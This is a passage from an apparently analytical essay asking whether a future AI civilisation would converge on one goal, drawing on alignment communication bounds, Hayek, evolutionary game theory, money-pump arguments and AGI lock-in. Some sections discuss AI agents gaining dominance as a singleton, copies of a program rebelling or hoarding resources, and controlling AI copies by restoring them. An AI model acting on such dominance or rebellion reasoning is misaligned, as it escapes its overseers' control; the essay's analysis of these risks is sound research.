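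Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considered a harder case with N agents, some of them human, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a score to each of D possible states of the world. The agents may start with different priors. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most a small amount ε (epsilon). They must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ (delta), where δ is the chance of failure they are willing to accept.

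Suppose ten agents (N = 10) want to estimate a new law's effects on security and liberty (M = 2), each on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, they need a method with at least a 95 per cent chance of bringing all their estimates of each effect within 0.01 of one another.

The later version, by Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, emphasises a lower bound, which is an amount of communication that no method can avoid in the hardest cases. Once there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power or rationality removes this cost. The number of bits the agents must exchange grows at least in proportion to

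M × N² × log(1/ε).

With 100 objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01, this comes to about 66,000 if we use logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant of proportionality. With a million agents, it is about 7 × 10¹⁴. Increasing the precision has a much smaller effect, since reducing ε to 0.0001 only doubles the figure.

Nayebi also gives an upper bound by describing a method that reaches agreement. The number of messages it needs has two parts. The first is proportional to M × N² × D and comes from building a common prior. The second doesn't depend on D and rises steeply as ε and δ shrink. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the world, D is about a billion, and every further fact doubles it. With 30 facts and the same ten agents and 100 objectives, M × N² × D is about 10¹³. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages can still agree, but they need much longer.

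Limited agents also have to learn from samples, so they will miss some rare disasters. If an AI behaves terribly in one state out of a million and people test it in 100,000 random states, they have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating tests on the most dangerous situations. He also concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a smaller set or decide which values come first.

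The lower bound is a convincing warning about worst cases, but it doesn't show that ordinary agreement is infeasible. A language model that trains on tens of trillions of words or word fragments has already taken in something like 10¹⁵ bits, many of them about what people want. Training still has to resolve the same ambiguities, but bits are much easier to get from existing text than from new negotiation. AIs that began as copies of one program could avoid even more of this work, since they would start with the same prior and the same objectives.

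In another respect, Nayebi's framework makes agreement look too easy, because it assumes the agents are willing to adopt a common prior. The two farmers who disagree about rain might refuse, because each expects to gain from their bet. Even agents who agree on the M scores don't yet have a joint objective. They might all expect a law to raise security by 0.2 and lower liberty by 0.1, yet disagree about whether the trade-off is worthwhile. They would still have to bargain over how much weight to give each score.

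### Knowledge that nobody can collect

Economists had a similar argument about central planning long before it was applied to AI. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that a planner could not run an economy well because much of the relevant knowledge is about "particular circumstances of time and place" and never exists in one place. A shipper, for instance, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. By the time a central office had collected such facts and worked out a plan, many would be out of date.

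Hayek thought prices solved the problem by passing on only what people needed to know. If a tin mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. They don't have to know about the mine, and nobody has to work out which of them can most easily do without tin.

Some of this knowledge is also hard to put into words, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready without being able to write down a rule for it, so even an honest baker with unlimited time could not tell the planner everything.

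The economist Oskar Lange defended socialist planning against Hayek in the 1930s. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he argued that a computer could now solve the equations for supply and demand in less than a second, and described the market as a computing device of the pre-electronic age. But he accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

Lange's reply deals with calculation but not with Hayek's main point, since a computer can't solve equations until somebody supplies the numbers. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI could change this too, because it can turn tacit, local knowledge into data that a company can move and own, and can process much more data in one place. Cameras and sensors might record enough of what the baker does for a machine to learn when dough is ready, even if nobody states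 the rule.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig combine this with an economic theory of ownership. If the baker alone knows how to get the best from an oven, it may be efficient for the baker to own it, because an owner has more reason to develop and use that knowledge. If that knowledge is in the company's AI, the case for the baker owning the oven is weaker, and control may move to head office. They conclude that AI could make central control more efficient than it was.

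This is a good answer to Hayek as long as the world being planned stays much the same. But planners and the people they plan for grow more complex together. Suppose there are a million firms, and a planner has 1,000 times as much computing power as any one of them. The planner has a thousandth of the firms' combined power. If every computer becomes 100 times faster, that ratio stays the same, but the firms can invent more products, change their plans more often and find cleverer ways round the planner's rules. A modern computer could probably have planned the economy of 1945, but a planner today would also have to plan industries that didn't exist then, such as software.

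The ratio would change if the planner acquired most of the computers. Whether AI favours central control therefore depends partly on who owns it, and so partly on whether one agent could get far ahead of the rest.

Hayek's argument is about central decisions, and McCluskey argued that a single goal doesn't require them. Agents with the same objective could each act on what they knew, and could use prices among themselves, as some large companies do between departments. An agent that needed tin would have no reason to exaggerate its need, because it would want the tin to go wherever it would do the most good. The agents would therefore be more honest with each other than traders in an ordinary market, though they would still have to discover the facts and pass them on.

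The problem is harder if the objective is partly tacit. People often find out what they value by making choices and living with the results. Someone may not know how much she values quiet until she has lived beside a motorway. If a civilisation's values are like this, its agents can't start with a complete objective. They would have to keep revising it as they learned, and agents in different places would learn different things. To stay unified, they would need to share what they learned quickly enough and agree on how each discovery should change the objective.

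## Whether competition leaves one strategy or many

Agents that never agree on an objective could still end up alike if competition eliminated every kind but one. Selection happens without a planner whenever agents differ, pass on their differences to copies, and leave different numbers of copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that evolutionary game theory can also describe changes in beliefs and norms. It could likewise describe a market in which companies copied whichever AI program earned the most.

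### Hawks and Doves

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the central concept into wide use in 1973. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of these conditions holds:

- S earns more against S than T does.
- S and T earn the same against S, but S earns more against T than T earns against itself.

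While T is rare, nearly all its opponents use S, so T spreads if it does better against S than S does against itself. If the two do equally well against S, T can become more common by luck, and then how well T does against itself starts to matter.

Maynard Smith and Price's best-known example is the Hawk–Dove game. Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 4, and an injured animal loses 6. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A Dove retreats from any attack, and two Doves share the prize. Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, so they average −1. The table gives the average payoff to the animal on the left.

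| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

A lone Hawk among Doves earns 4 while the others earn 2, so Hawks spread. A lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the others average −1, so Doves spread. If a proportion p of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns 4 − 5p on average and a Dove earns 2 − 2p. These are equal when p is two-thirds. Doves do better above that proportion and Hawks do better below it, so the population returns to two-thirds Hawks after a disturbance. Everyone averages two-thirds of a point at that mix, although they would all earn 2 if they were all Doves.

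The population can reach this balance in two ways. Two-thirds of the animals might always play Hawk, or every animal might play Hawk two-thirds of the time. The first population has two strategies and the second has one mixed strategy, but the payoffs are the same. So the number of strategies that selection leaves depends partly on how we count them.

The result also depends on how harmful an injury is. If an injury subtracted only 2 from a Hawk's payoff, Hawks would average 1 against each other and would replace the Doves completely.

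The animals might also notice which one reached the prize first. Suppose each animal fights when it arrived first, as the owner, and retreats when it arrived second, as the intruder. Nobody gets hurt, and each earns 2 on average. An invading Hawk would get 4 as owner and −1 as intruder, for an average of 1.5, and an invading Dove would average 1. Respect for ownership is therefore stable. But the opposite custom, in which owners always give way to intruders, is just as stable with these payoffs. Two isolated populations could each settle on a single strategy and still behave in opposite ways.

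### Games with no stable strategy

Some games have no evolutionarily stable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if a population always makes the same move, the move that beats it can invade. The only other candidate is to play each move a third of the time. But rock and this mixture both average 0 against the mixture, and both average 0 against rock. Because the mixture does no better than rock against either opponent, it isn't evolutionarily stable, and the population can drift away from it.

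In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described a natural version among side-blotched lizards in California. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males, which resemble females, sneak into the territories of orange-throated males, but blue-throated males guard their mates well against them. Whenever one type becomes common, the type that beats it does well, so each type becomes common in turn.

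If the swings are large, chance may eliminate one type. If scissors died out, for example, paper would beat rock and become the only surviving strategy, even though a single pair of scissors could start to replace it.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a more important case, because players who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection. A well-known strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that strategies like this were evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy is. (A pure strategy leaves nothing to chance.)

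The payoffs used earlier illustrate the difficulty. Each player earns 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and when only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. A more forgiving player, who retaliates only after two defections in a row, also earns 30 with them, so selection does not remove it.

If a few suspicious players join, who defect in the first round and then play tit for tat, forgiving players spread and tit-for-tat players decline. A tit-for-tat player and a suspicious player take turns defecting in retaliation, so the tit-for-tat player earns only 25. A forgiving player overlooks the opening defection, so both cooperate afterwards and it earns 27. But suspicious players earn 32 against forgiving ones, who earn only 30 with each other, so suspicious players can spread next.

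Constant defection has the same weakness. Suspicious players behave exactly like constant defectors when they play against constant defectors. But over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat player, a suspicious player scores 25 and a constant defector scores 14, so a few tit-for-tat players are enough to give suspicious players an advantage.

This result depends on whether players meet repeatedly and whether they make mistakes. According to *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, a series of papers proved that the repeated game has no evolutionarily stable strategy when players maintain long-term relationships. If they meet only once, defection is stable. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that a pure strategy can be stable if there is always some chance of a mistake and the strategy is the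 best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes help because they expose differences between strategies that would otherwise behave identically. For example, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation both cooperate when they meet, until one defects by accident.

Real agents make mistakes, so the 1989 result is probably the better guide. It still allows more than one outcome, because both constant defection and a modified version of tit for tat are stable under these conditions. A population could settle on either, depending on where it started.

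### Why one species does not replace the rest

The competitive exclusion principle in ecology seems to favour a single winner. It states that two species limited by exactly the same resource can't coexist indefinitely under constant conditions. The principle generalises a result from the 1930s, when the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food. Each thrived alone, but when he put them together, one drove the other to extinction.

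Even a small advantage is enough for one type to become far more common than another. If one type leaves 1 per cent more offspring than the other in each generation, and they start with equal numbers, it outnumbers the other by about 145 to 1 after 500 generations.

Yet a pond can contain hundreds of species, for several reasons:

- They use different resources. Another pair of Gause's species survived together because one fed mainly on bacteria suspended in the water and the other on yeast at the bottom.
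- Conditions change. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked how so many species of plankton could live on the same few nutrients, and suggested that the seasons might change before any of them could win.
- Rarity can be an advantage. R. A. Fisher used this idea in 1930 to explain why most species have about as many males as females, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If 10 males and 40 females have 120 young, a male averages 12 and a female 3, so parents who have sons get more grandchildren until the numbers even out.
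- Distance protects the losers. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied three strains of bacteria that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. All three survived on a plate, where they competed only with their neighbours, but only one survived in a shaken flask.

The bacteria may be the most useful comparison for a civilisation. If its agents could copy themselves anywhere within seconds, they would be something like the bacteria in the shaken flask. If they lived around distant stars, they would be more like the colonies on the plate, and local winners could last much longer.

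Coexistence also depends on trade-offs. A bird with a beak made for cracking large seeds is bad at picking up small ones, so a rival can live on the small ones. An agent that could redesign its tools for every task might escape many of these trade-offs and take over niches that would otherwise support different species.

### When an agent can change the game

Believers in dominance can reply that these results concern fixed strategies in fixed games. A Hawk can't decide to become a Dove, and neither can change how much an injury harms it. An intelligent agent could learn from its opponents or alter the payoffs.

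A strategy that can recognise its opponents does not necessarily take over the population. Suppose a new agent can tell Hawks from Doves, and it retreats from Hawks, attacks Doves and shares with its own kind. In a population that is two-thirds Hawk, it averages 4/3, twice what the others earn, so it spreads and eventually replaces the Doves. But it earns 0 against a Hawk and 2 against its own kind, just as a Dove did. Hawks therefore survive because the new agent retreats from them, and the population returns to two-thirds Hawk.

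An agent that could change the payoffs would be a bigger threat. Suppose it can defeat any Hawk without being hurt. It wins 4 from everyone else, and each Hawk that fights it loses 6, so the Hawks disappear. But as its copies become common, they meet each other more often. If these evenly matched copies fight, they average −1, and Doves can survive among them by retreating. The population again settles at two-thirds fighters and one-third Doves.

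If the copies share prizes with each other instead, they earn 2 from every meeting, and neither Hawks nor Doves can invade. So superior power leaves one strategy in control only if it belongs to a single agent or to agents that cooperate. An agent that had grown far beyond all its rivals would meet this condition, because it would have no equals to fight.

### Skill and cycles

Another argument for a single winner is that cycles may become less important as players improve. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that the strategies in games people enjoy are arranged like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of styles that can beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everybody.

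The cycles in the middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the one before it. In their proof, the players spend the opening placing stones in patterns that identify their strategies. They then arrange the result according to a fixed list of which strategy beats which, and this list can contain any cycle. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so we can't learn much about strong players from such cycles.

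To study more ordinary strategies, the researchers sampled roughly 1,000 agents per game. Most were standard search programs of different strengths, and some were set up to lose. They found the mixture of agents that no other agent could beat on average, set its members aside as the top layer, and repeated the process with the rest. In games such as noughts and crosses and Connect Four, the layers were largest at middling levels of skill and shrank towards the top. But even in Go on a 3×3 board, the top layer contained several styles.

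This evidence is suggestive, but the method may exaggerate the effect. Strong search programs of the same kind tend to find the same good moves, so a wider range of strong agents might have produced more variety. A later study by Ricky Sanjaya, Jun Wang and Yaodong Yang found the spinning-top shape in more than a billion chess games between humans, which partly answers this worry.

A more serious problem is that people choose games in which practice helps. In the game Blotto, two players secretly divide their soldiers between several battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins. With six soldiers and three battlefields, 0-4-2 beats 4-2-0, 2-0-4 beats 0-4-2, and 4-2-0 beats 2-0-4. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the layers in Blotto kept growing as skill increased. A struggle for control of the world would probably resemble Blotto in this respect, since each side would have to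 divide limited resources between many fronts without knowing the other's plans.

Cycles can also appear at superhuman levels in games that depend heavily on skill. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by luring it into blunders. The new programs were not good at Go in general. Human amateurs could beat an early version, though KataGo would easily have beaten the same amateurs. A perfect Go player would have no such weakness, but a player can be far better than any human and still far from perfect.

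### One kind of intelligence or many

Whether one design would eventually win depends partly on what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views. Realists think that intelligence is a single capacity, which systems have to different degrees, and that there is an optimal way to turn computing resources into success across environments. Pluralists think that there are many kinds of intelligence, each suited to a particular setting, and that no common scale can rank them.

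Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of how far and in what direction they have walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist can answer that both methods are approximate solutions to one problem, finding a good route with limited information. A pluralist would reply that the ant isn't solving that problem and that we have imposed it.

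Oldenburg and colleagues use the distinction to explain why researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, not to decide who is right. They point out that pluralism has a drawback, because if every successful adaptation counts as intelligence, calling something intelligent explains very little.

The dispute matters less for competition than it seems, because one kind of intelligence could be best overall without driving out the others. Suppose an ant-like navigator scores 9 in deserts and 3 in forests, and a landmark user scores 4 and 8. A designer who understands both might build a generalist that scores 8 and 7. If deserts and forests are equally common, the generalist has the highest average, so a realist could reasonably call it the most intelligent. But each specialist still beats it in the habitat that suits that specialist. The generalist would win only if agents had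 to move between deserts and forests, or if it could become as good as each specialist.

### Whether selection chooses goals

If competition can favour some strategies, it might also favour some goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which argued that an AI devoted to paperclips would be at a disadvantage, also holds that selection turns means into ends. For instance, an ancestral urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the cosmic microwave background. Because intelligence improves every other means, the essay predicts that the most successful agents will value increasing it for its own sake.

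The prediction depends on how much other goals slow an agent's growth. Among competitors, even a 1 per cent reduction would eventually be fatal. But an agent that wanted paperclips could behave just like its competitors, and wait until it had won to work out what counted as a paperclip. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions. According to the essay, an agent can pursue intelligence merely as a means, but a narrow goal probably wouldn't survive as the agent reflected and its understanding of the world changed.

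Critics replied that this argument needs competitors, and an agent that had won would have none. Whether selection could start again among its own parts is a separate question. They also objected that there are endless ways to become more intelligent. Mathematics alone can grow in countless directions, and two agents that both loved it could want the same computers for different problems. The second objection is especially damaging to the idea that selection would produce a single goal, because it applies even if the essay is right about what selection favours.

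The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks evolution produces agents with no single goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) builds on the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of vicarious selectors, which are internal mechanisms that select in advance, in place of natural selection. For example, a bitter taste can make an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison harms it. Evolution has added many such mechanisms, from pain and immune responses to social norms. They address different problems and often conflict, and Heylighen argues that nothing combines them into one utility function. He considers the conflicts useful because when one mechanism favours an extreme response, others tend to counteract it.

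Heylighen gives a convincing account of how organisms came to work, but he goes too far in arguing that no agent could run its life by one utility function. His reason is that even a game of chess has far too many possible sequences of moves to evaluate. That rules out perfect maximisation, but chess programs still pursue the single aim of winning by using estimates and rules of thumb. Changing desires also don't always show that an agent lacks a single ranking. Heylighen observes that we eat freely when hungry and remember our diets when we are not, but a utility function can give food a higher value when a person is hungry.

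His argument also depends on people doing the selecting. He thinks present AI systems have no drive to dominate because people select them for usefulness, whereas organisms had to compete for resources. If AI systems competed directly with each other, and those that gained the most resources made the most copies, his account of organisms would give us reason to expect similar drives in them.

### One strategy without one goal

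Even if competition left only one strategy, it might not leave one goal. Suppose every surviving agent is a copy of the same program, and each copy tries to maximise the resources that it controls. The agents would behave identically in the same position, but they do not share a goal, because each wants the resources for itself. They would share one if each copy instead tried to maximise the total number of paperclips in existence.

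A shared goal can also go with many strategies. The possible combinations are:

| | Shared goal | Separate goals |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy | Copies that want as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them | Copies that each want to own the most paperclips |
| Many strategies | A firm whose teams use different methods to serve one aim | Species competing in a forest |

Selection often favours separate goals, because an agent that keeps resources for its own copies tends to leave more copies than one that gives resources away. But agents with a shared goal can do better if they recognise each other. Suppose some agents, the sharers, cooperate only with those they believe share their goal, while all others, the outsiders, always defect. With the earlier payoffs, two sharers earn 3 each and two outsiders earn 1 each. If sharers never mistake an outsider for a sharer, they have an advantage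 however rare they are.

Mistakes make this harder, because an outsider who passes as a sharer earns 5 and leaves the sharer with nothing. If sharers always recognise each other but outsiders fool them a tenth of the time, sharers spread only once they make up about 6 per cent of the population. That threshold rises to about 27 per cent if outsiders fool them three-tenths of the time, and if outsiders fool them half the time, sharers can't spread at all.

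## Whether a unified agent would stay unified

Suppose conquest, merger or competition has left a civilisation with a single goal. Its parts would still do different work and see different things, so they might develop different goals again. One argument that they would stay unified is that division wastes resources, and a rational enough agent would notice the waste and remove its cause.

### Money pumps

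Ann, Ben and Cleo, whose majority votes about the river formed a cycle, could lose money this way. Suppose they have approved the dam, and a contractor charges $1 million for each change of plan. Ben and Cleo vote to replace the dam with the reserve, and Ann and Ben then vote to replace the reserve with the port. Finally, Ann and Cleo vote to replace the port with the dam, so the group has paid $3 million and is back to its original plan.

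A scheme like the contractor's is called a money pump, and it works less well on people who can foresee it. If the contractor announced all three offers at the start, the group could work out that moving from the reserve to the port would lead back to the dam. Ben and Cleo would block that move, and the group would pay once and stop at the reserve. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore sets a stricter test. To establish a requirement of rationality, a money-pump argument must show that otherwise rational agents who violated it could end up paying for what they could have kept for free, even if they knew in advance what choices they would face.

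Yudkowsky built a general argument on such losses in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing, because she bought oranges for 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3. Yudkowsky argued that if no consistent set of exchange rates fits an agent's trades, the agent could have rearranged them to get more of something without giving up anything else.

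The same reasoning applies to an organisation with many parts. Yudkowsky imagined a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million, while $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses is expected to save 100 people. If the surgeons' budget paid for the transplant and the nurses' budget couldn't cover the training, the hospital would save far more people by moving the money. A civilisation whose parts valued things differently would have many such mismatches. It could remove them by adopting one set of exchange rates between the things its parts value, and those shared rates would make up most of a single objective.

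But agents can have the same exchange rates without having the same goal. If two farmers can both trade at a rate of one orange to two apples, each will trade until one more orange is worth two apples to him. Neither can then gain by trading with the other, though each still wants the fruit for himself.

A singleton has no outsiders to exploit it. If the river contractor belongs to the same civilisation as Ann, Ben and Cleo, most of the $3 million has only moved from one part of the civilisation to another. That could be worse for unity than wasting the money, because inconsistent choices would enrich whichever part had learned to profit from them.

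### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Yudkowsky treated his fruit example as one of a large family of coherence theorems that all point towards maximising expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose strategies worse than some available alternative. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

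Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the extra dollar, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

Someone could try to exploit the gap by getting the agent to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, which it doesn't rank below them, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. The agent would have lost a dollar. But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee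 the offers, the policy never requires it to act against those preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions all assume Completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences could resist those arguments too.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that logic alone turns every capable agent into a utility maximiser. But the policy requires a good memory, which could be a serious burden for a large population. Suppose a western branch swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, then sends the album east. If the eastern branch doesn't know what the western branch gave up, it may swap the album for the egg.

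### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth had earlier argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that we can represent an agent with gaps as a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member objects. An example from *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, shows how this works. David and John share a pizza and rate the toppings like this:

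| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They would both swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. No series of swaps can return them to the topping they started with at a loss, because every swap they accept raises both ratings.

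The pair has no utility function. If we treat each refusal as indifference, anchovy must have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but David and John always prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they aren't circular. He thought financial markets were an example. What a market as a whole will buy depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, and that distribution can differ between two markets with the same prices. No trader will agree to give up wealth, so the market has no preference for one distribution over another. Wentworth guessed that humans are also more like committees than single optimisers.

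If he was right, an agent could be thoroughly divided and still impossible to exploit. But Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, later persuaded him that the committee was missing something. Suppose that on half their evenings David and John start with mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they keep what they have, and David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they both agree to give up those vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and David averages 2.5 and John 2.

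If the pepperoni offer comes twice as often as the anchovy offer, David gains nothing by signing, so the deal has to change. They can toss a coin once, when they sign, and let David keep his veto if it lands tails. Each then expects to gain a third of a point. Wentworth and Lorell argue that deals like this give a committee an incentive to fill the gaps in its preferences until it acts like a single utility maximiser.

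David and John could get some of these gains without filling every gap. If they knew that a pepperoni offer would follow an anchovy offer on the same evening, they could accept both in turn and keep their vetoes for other occasions. If they weren't sure what was coming, they could compare whole plans and reject any that was worse for both of them than another. But Critch and Russell proved that a plan that passes this test maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. So if David and John chose one such plan for the rest of their lives and kept to it, they would look like a single agent. However, they had no shared preference for that plan over the others that passed, so they may not stay united when one of them wants to change it.

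*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which Soares also published in 2023, sets out the disagreement. One speaker thinks real systems usually meet only the weak standard that nobody can pump money out of them. The other thinks a market of sufficiently competent traders would meet a stronger standard and take every certain gain. Rationality gives a divided agent a reason to unite, but the parts of a civilisation would need enforceable contracts to meet the stronger standard, so the obstacles to merger apply here too.

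### Bodies and cancers

Living organisms are the best evidence that a vast number of parts can serve one goal. A human body has around 30 trillion cells, and nearly all of them work for the whole body. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argued that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits contribute to one overall goal, such as survival and reproduction. Conflict between an organism's genes can weaken this unity.

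A body's cells all descend from one fertilised egg, so they have almost the same genes. Only the germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, normally leaves descendants after the body dies. Together, these facts strongly favour cooperation. A liver cell that harms the body by multiplying normally leaves no lasting descendants, but by doing its job it helps copies of its genes reach the next generation.

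About one person in five develops cancer. As cells divide they pick up mutations, and a mutation that makes a cell multiply faster spreads within the body, even though it will die with the patient. If each of the body's 30 trillion cells had the same independent chance of starting a cancer, a chance of about 1 in 130 trillion would be enough to give the person a one in five risk. So even when each part of a very large agent is extremely reliable, some part can still fail.

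A larger agent doesn't have to be more prone to rebellion by its parts, because policing can improve with size. Elephants have far more cells than people but seem to die of cancer less often. This may be partly because they have about 20 copies of a gene that helps to stop damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one from each parent. But a few cancers have spread beyond the body they began in. A venereal tumour found in dogs all over the world began in one animal thousands of years ago, and its cells have outlived that animal by spreading from dog to dog.

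Genes can also spread at the expense of others within the germ line. Each of a parent's two versions of a gene normally has an even chance of reaching a given child. In house mice, a group of linked genes called the *t* haplotype reaches as many as nine in ten of a male carrier's young because it impairs sperm that lack it. Mice that inherit two copies often die before birth, and the males that survive are often sterile. This also prevents the mouse's other genes from being passed on, so selection favours any of them that can suppress the *t* haplotype. In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament because most genes benefit when the few that spread at the others' expense are suppressed.

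Copies of one program start out identical, as cells nearly do, and engineers could keep them more alike than cells by checking them for changes. But they don't have a germ line. Any copy with access to a computer can make further copies, so a program would gain much more by rebelling than a liver cell would. A designer could imitate the germ line by letting only one well-guarded facility produce new copies. The designer would also have to make sure that the copies all wanted the same outcome, rather than each wanting resources for itself.

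Identical programs also share weaknesses, so a computer virus or misleading argument that corrupted one copy could corrupt them all, whereas an ordinary cancer has to start separately in each patient. If the corruption reached only some copies, it would divide them. If it changed them all in the same way, they would stay unified but pursue the wrong goal.

### Unity without an enemy

Human groups lack the biological ties that hold a body together, and Tivy thinks dominant powers decay from within once no enemy unites them. There is good evidence that danger brings people together. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies covering more than 40 countries. People who had experienced wartime violence tended to take a greater part in community life and cooperate more.

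This supports only part of Tivy's claim. The extra cooperation was local and may have mainly benefited people's own groups, so violence inside a large state might strengthen its factions more than the state. The effect also outlasted the fighting, which suggests that habits of cooperation can survive without an enemy. Even if danger increases cooperation, it doesn't follow that safety destroys it. Human reactions to danger evolved, so the designer of an artificial mind could leave them out, or make its parts as loyal in peacetime as people are under attack.

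A singleton would have no rivals, so it would also avoid much of what brings states down. Bostrom pointed out that when a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may leave. He saw this as a protection that a bad singleton would take away. The lack of rivals is also a reason to expect a singleton to last longer than an empire.

### The case for lock-in

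In a series of essays on how AI might make this the most important century in history, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that this part of his case was pretty hand-wavy and had no in-depth report behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the case in much more detail in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022).

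Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI with the full range of human abilities would make it possible to build an institution that competently pursued almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. They don't claim that anyone will do this.

Their argument begins with storage. Human institutions lose sight of their founders' aims partly because the founders die and leave only documents and other people's memories. A digital file can be copied exactly, and error correction can keep the copies accurate. Suppose an institution describes its values in a trillion bits and keeps 21 copies. Each bit in each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing in a year. Once a year, the institution resets every bit to the value found in most of the copies, so a bit is lost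 only if it changes in 11 or more copies in the same year. The chance of losing even one bit over a billion years is about 1 in 3 million.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A flood that destroys one archive won't damage another on a different continent, but an official with authority to edit all 21 copies could corrupt them in an afternoon. The institution's main problem would therefore be controlling the people who have access to the files.

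It could use AI systems for this and keep exact copies of them. An institution could store an entire mind, such as an AI or a detailed digital emulation of a human brain, and restart it at any time. It could then compare the agents now in charge with the originals, or replace those agents with fresh copies.

Regular replacement would also slow the evolution of rivals inside the institution. Suppose the population stays the same size, but a rare variant copies itself 10 per cent more each year than the other agents. If the institution restores a random tenth of all agents to the original every year, the variant's numbers change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 a year, so it slowly dies out. If the institution restores only a twentieth, the factor is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. This growth is hardly noticeable at first, but it would turn one agent into more than 3 billion in 500 years.

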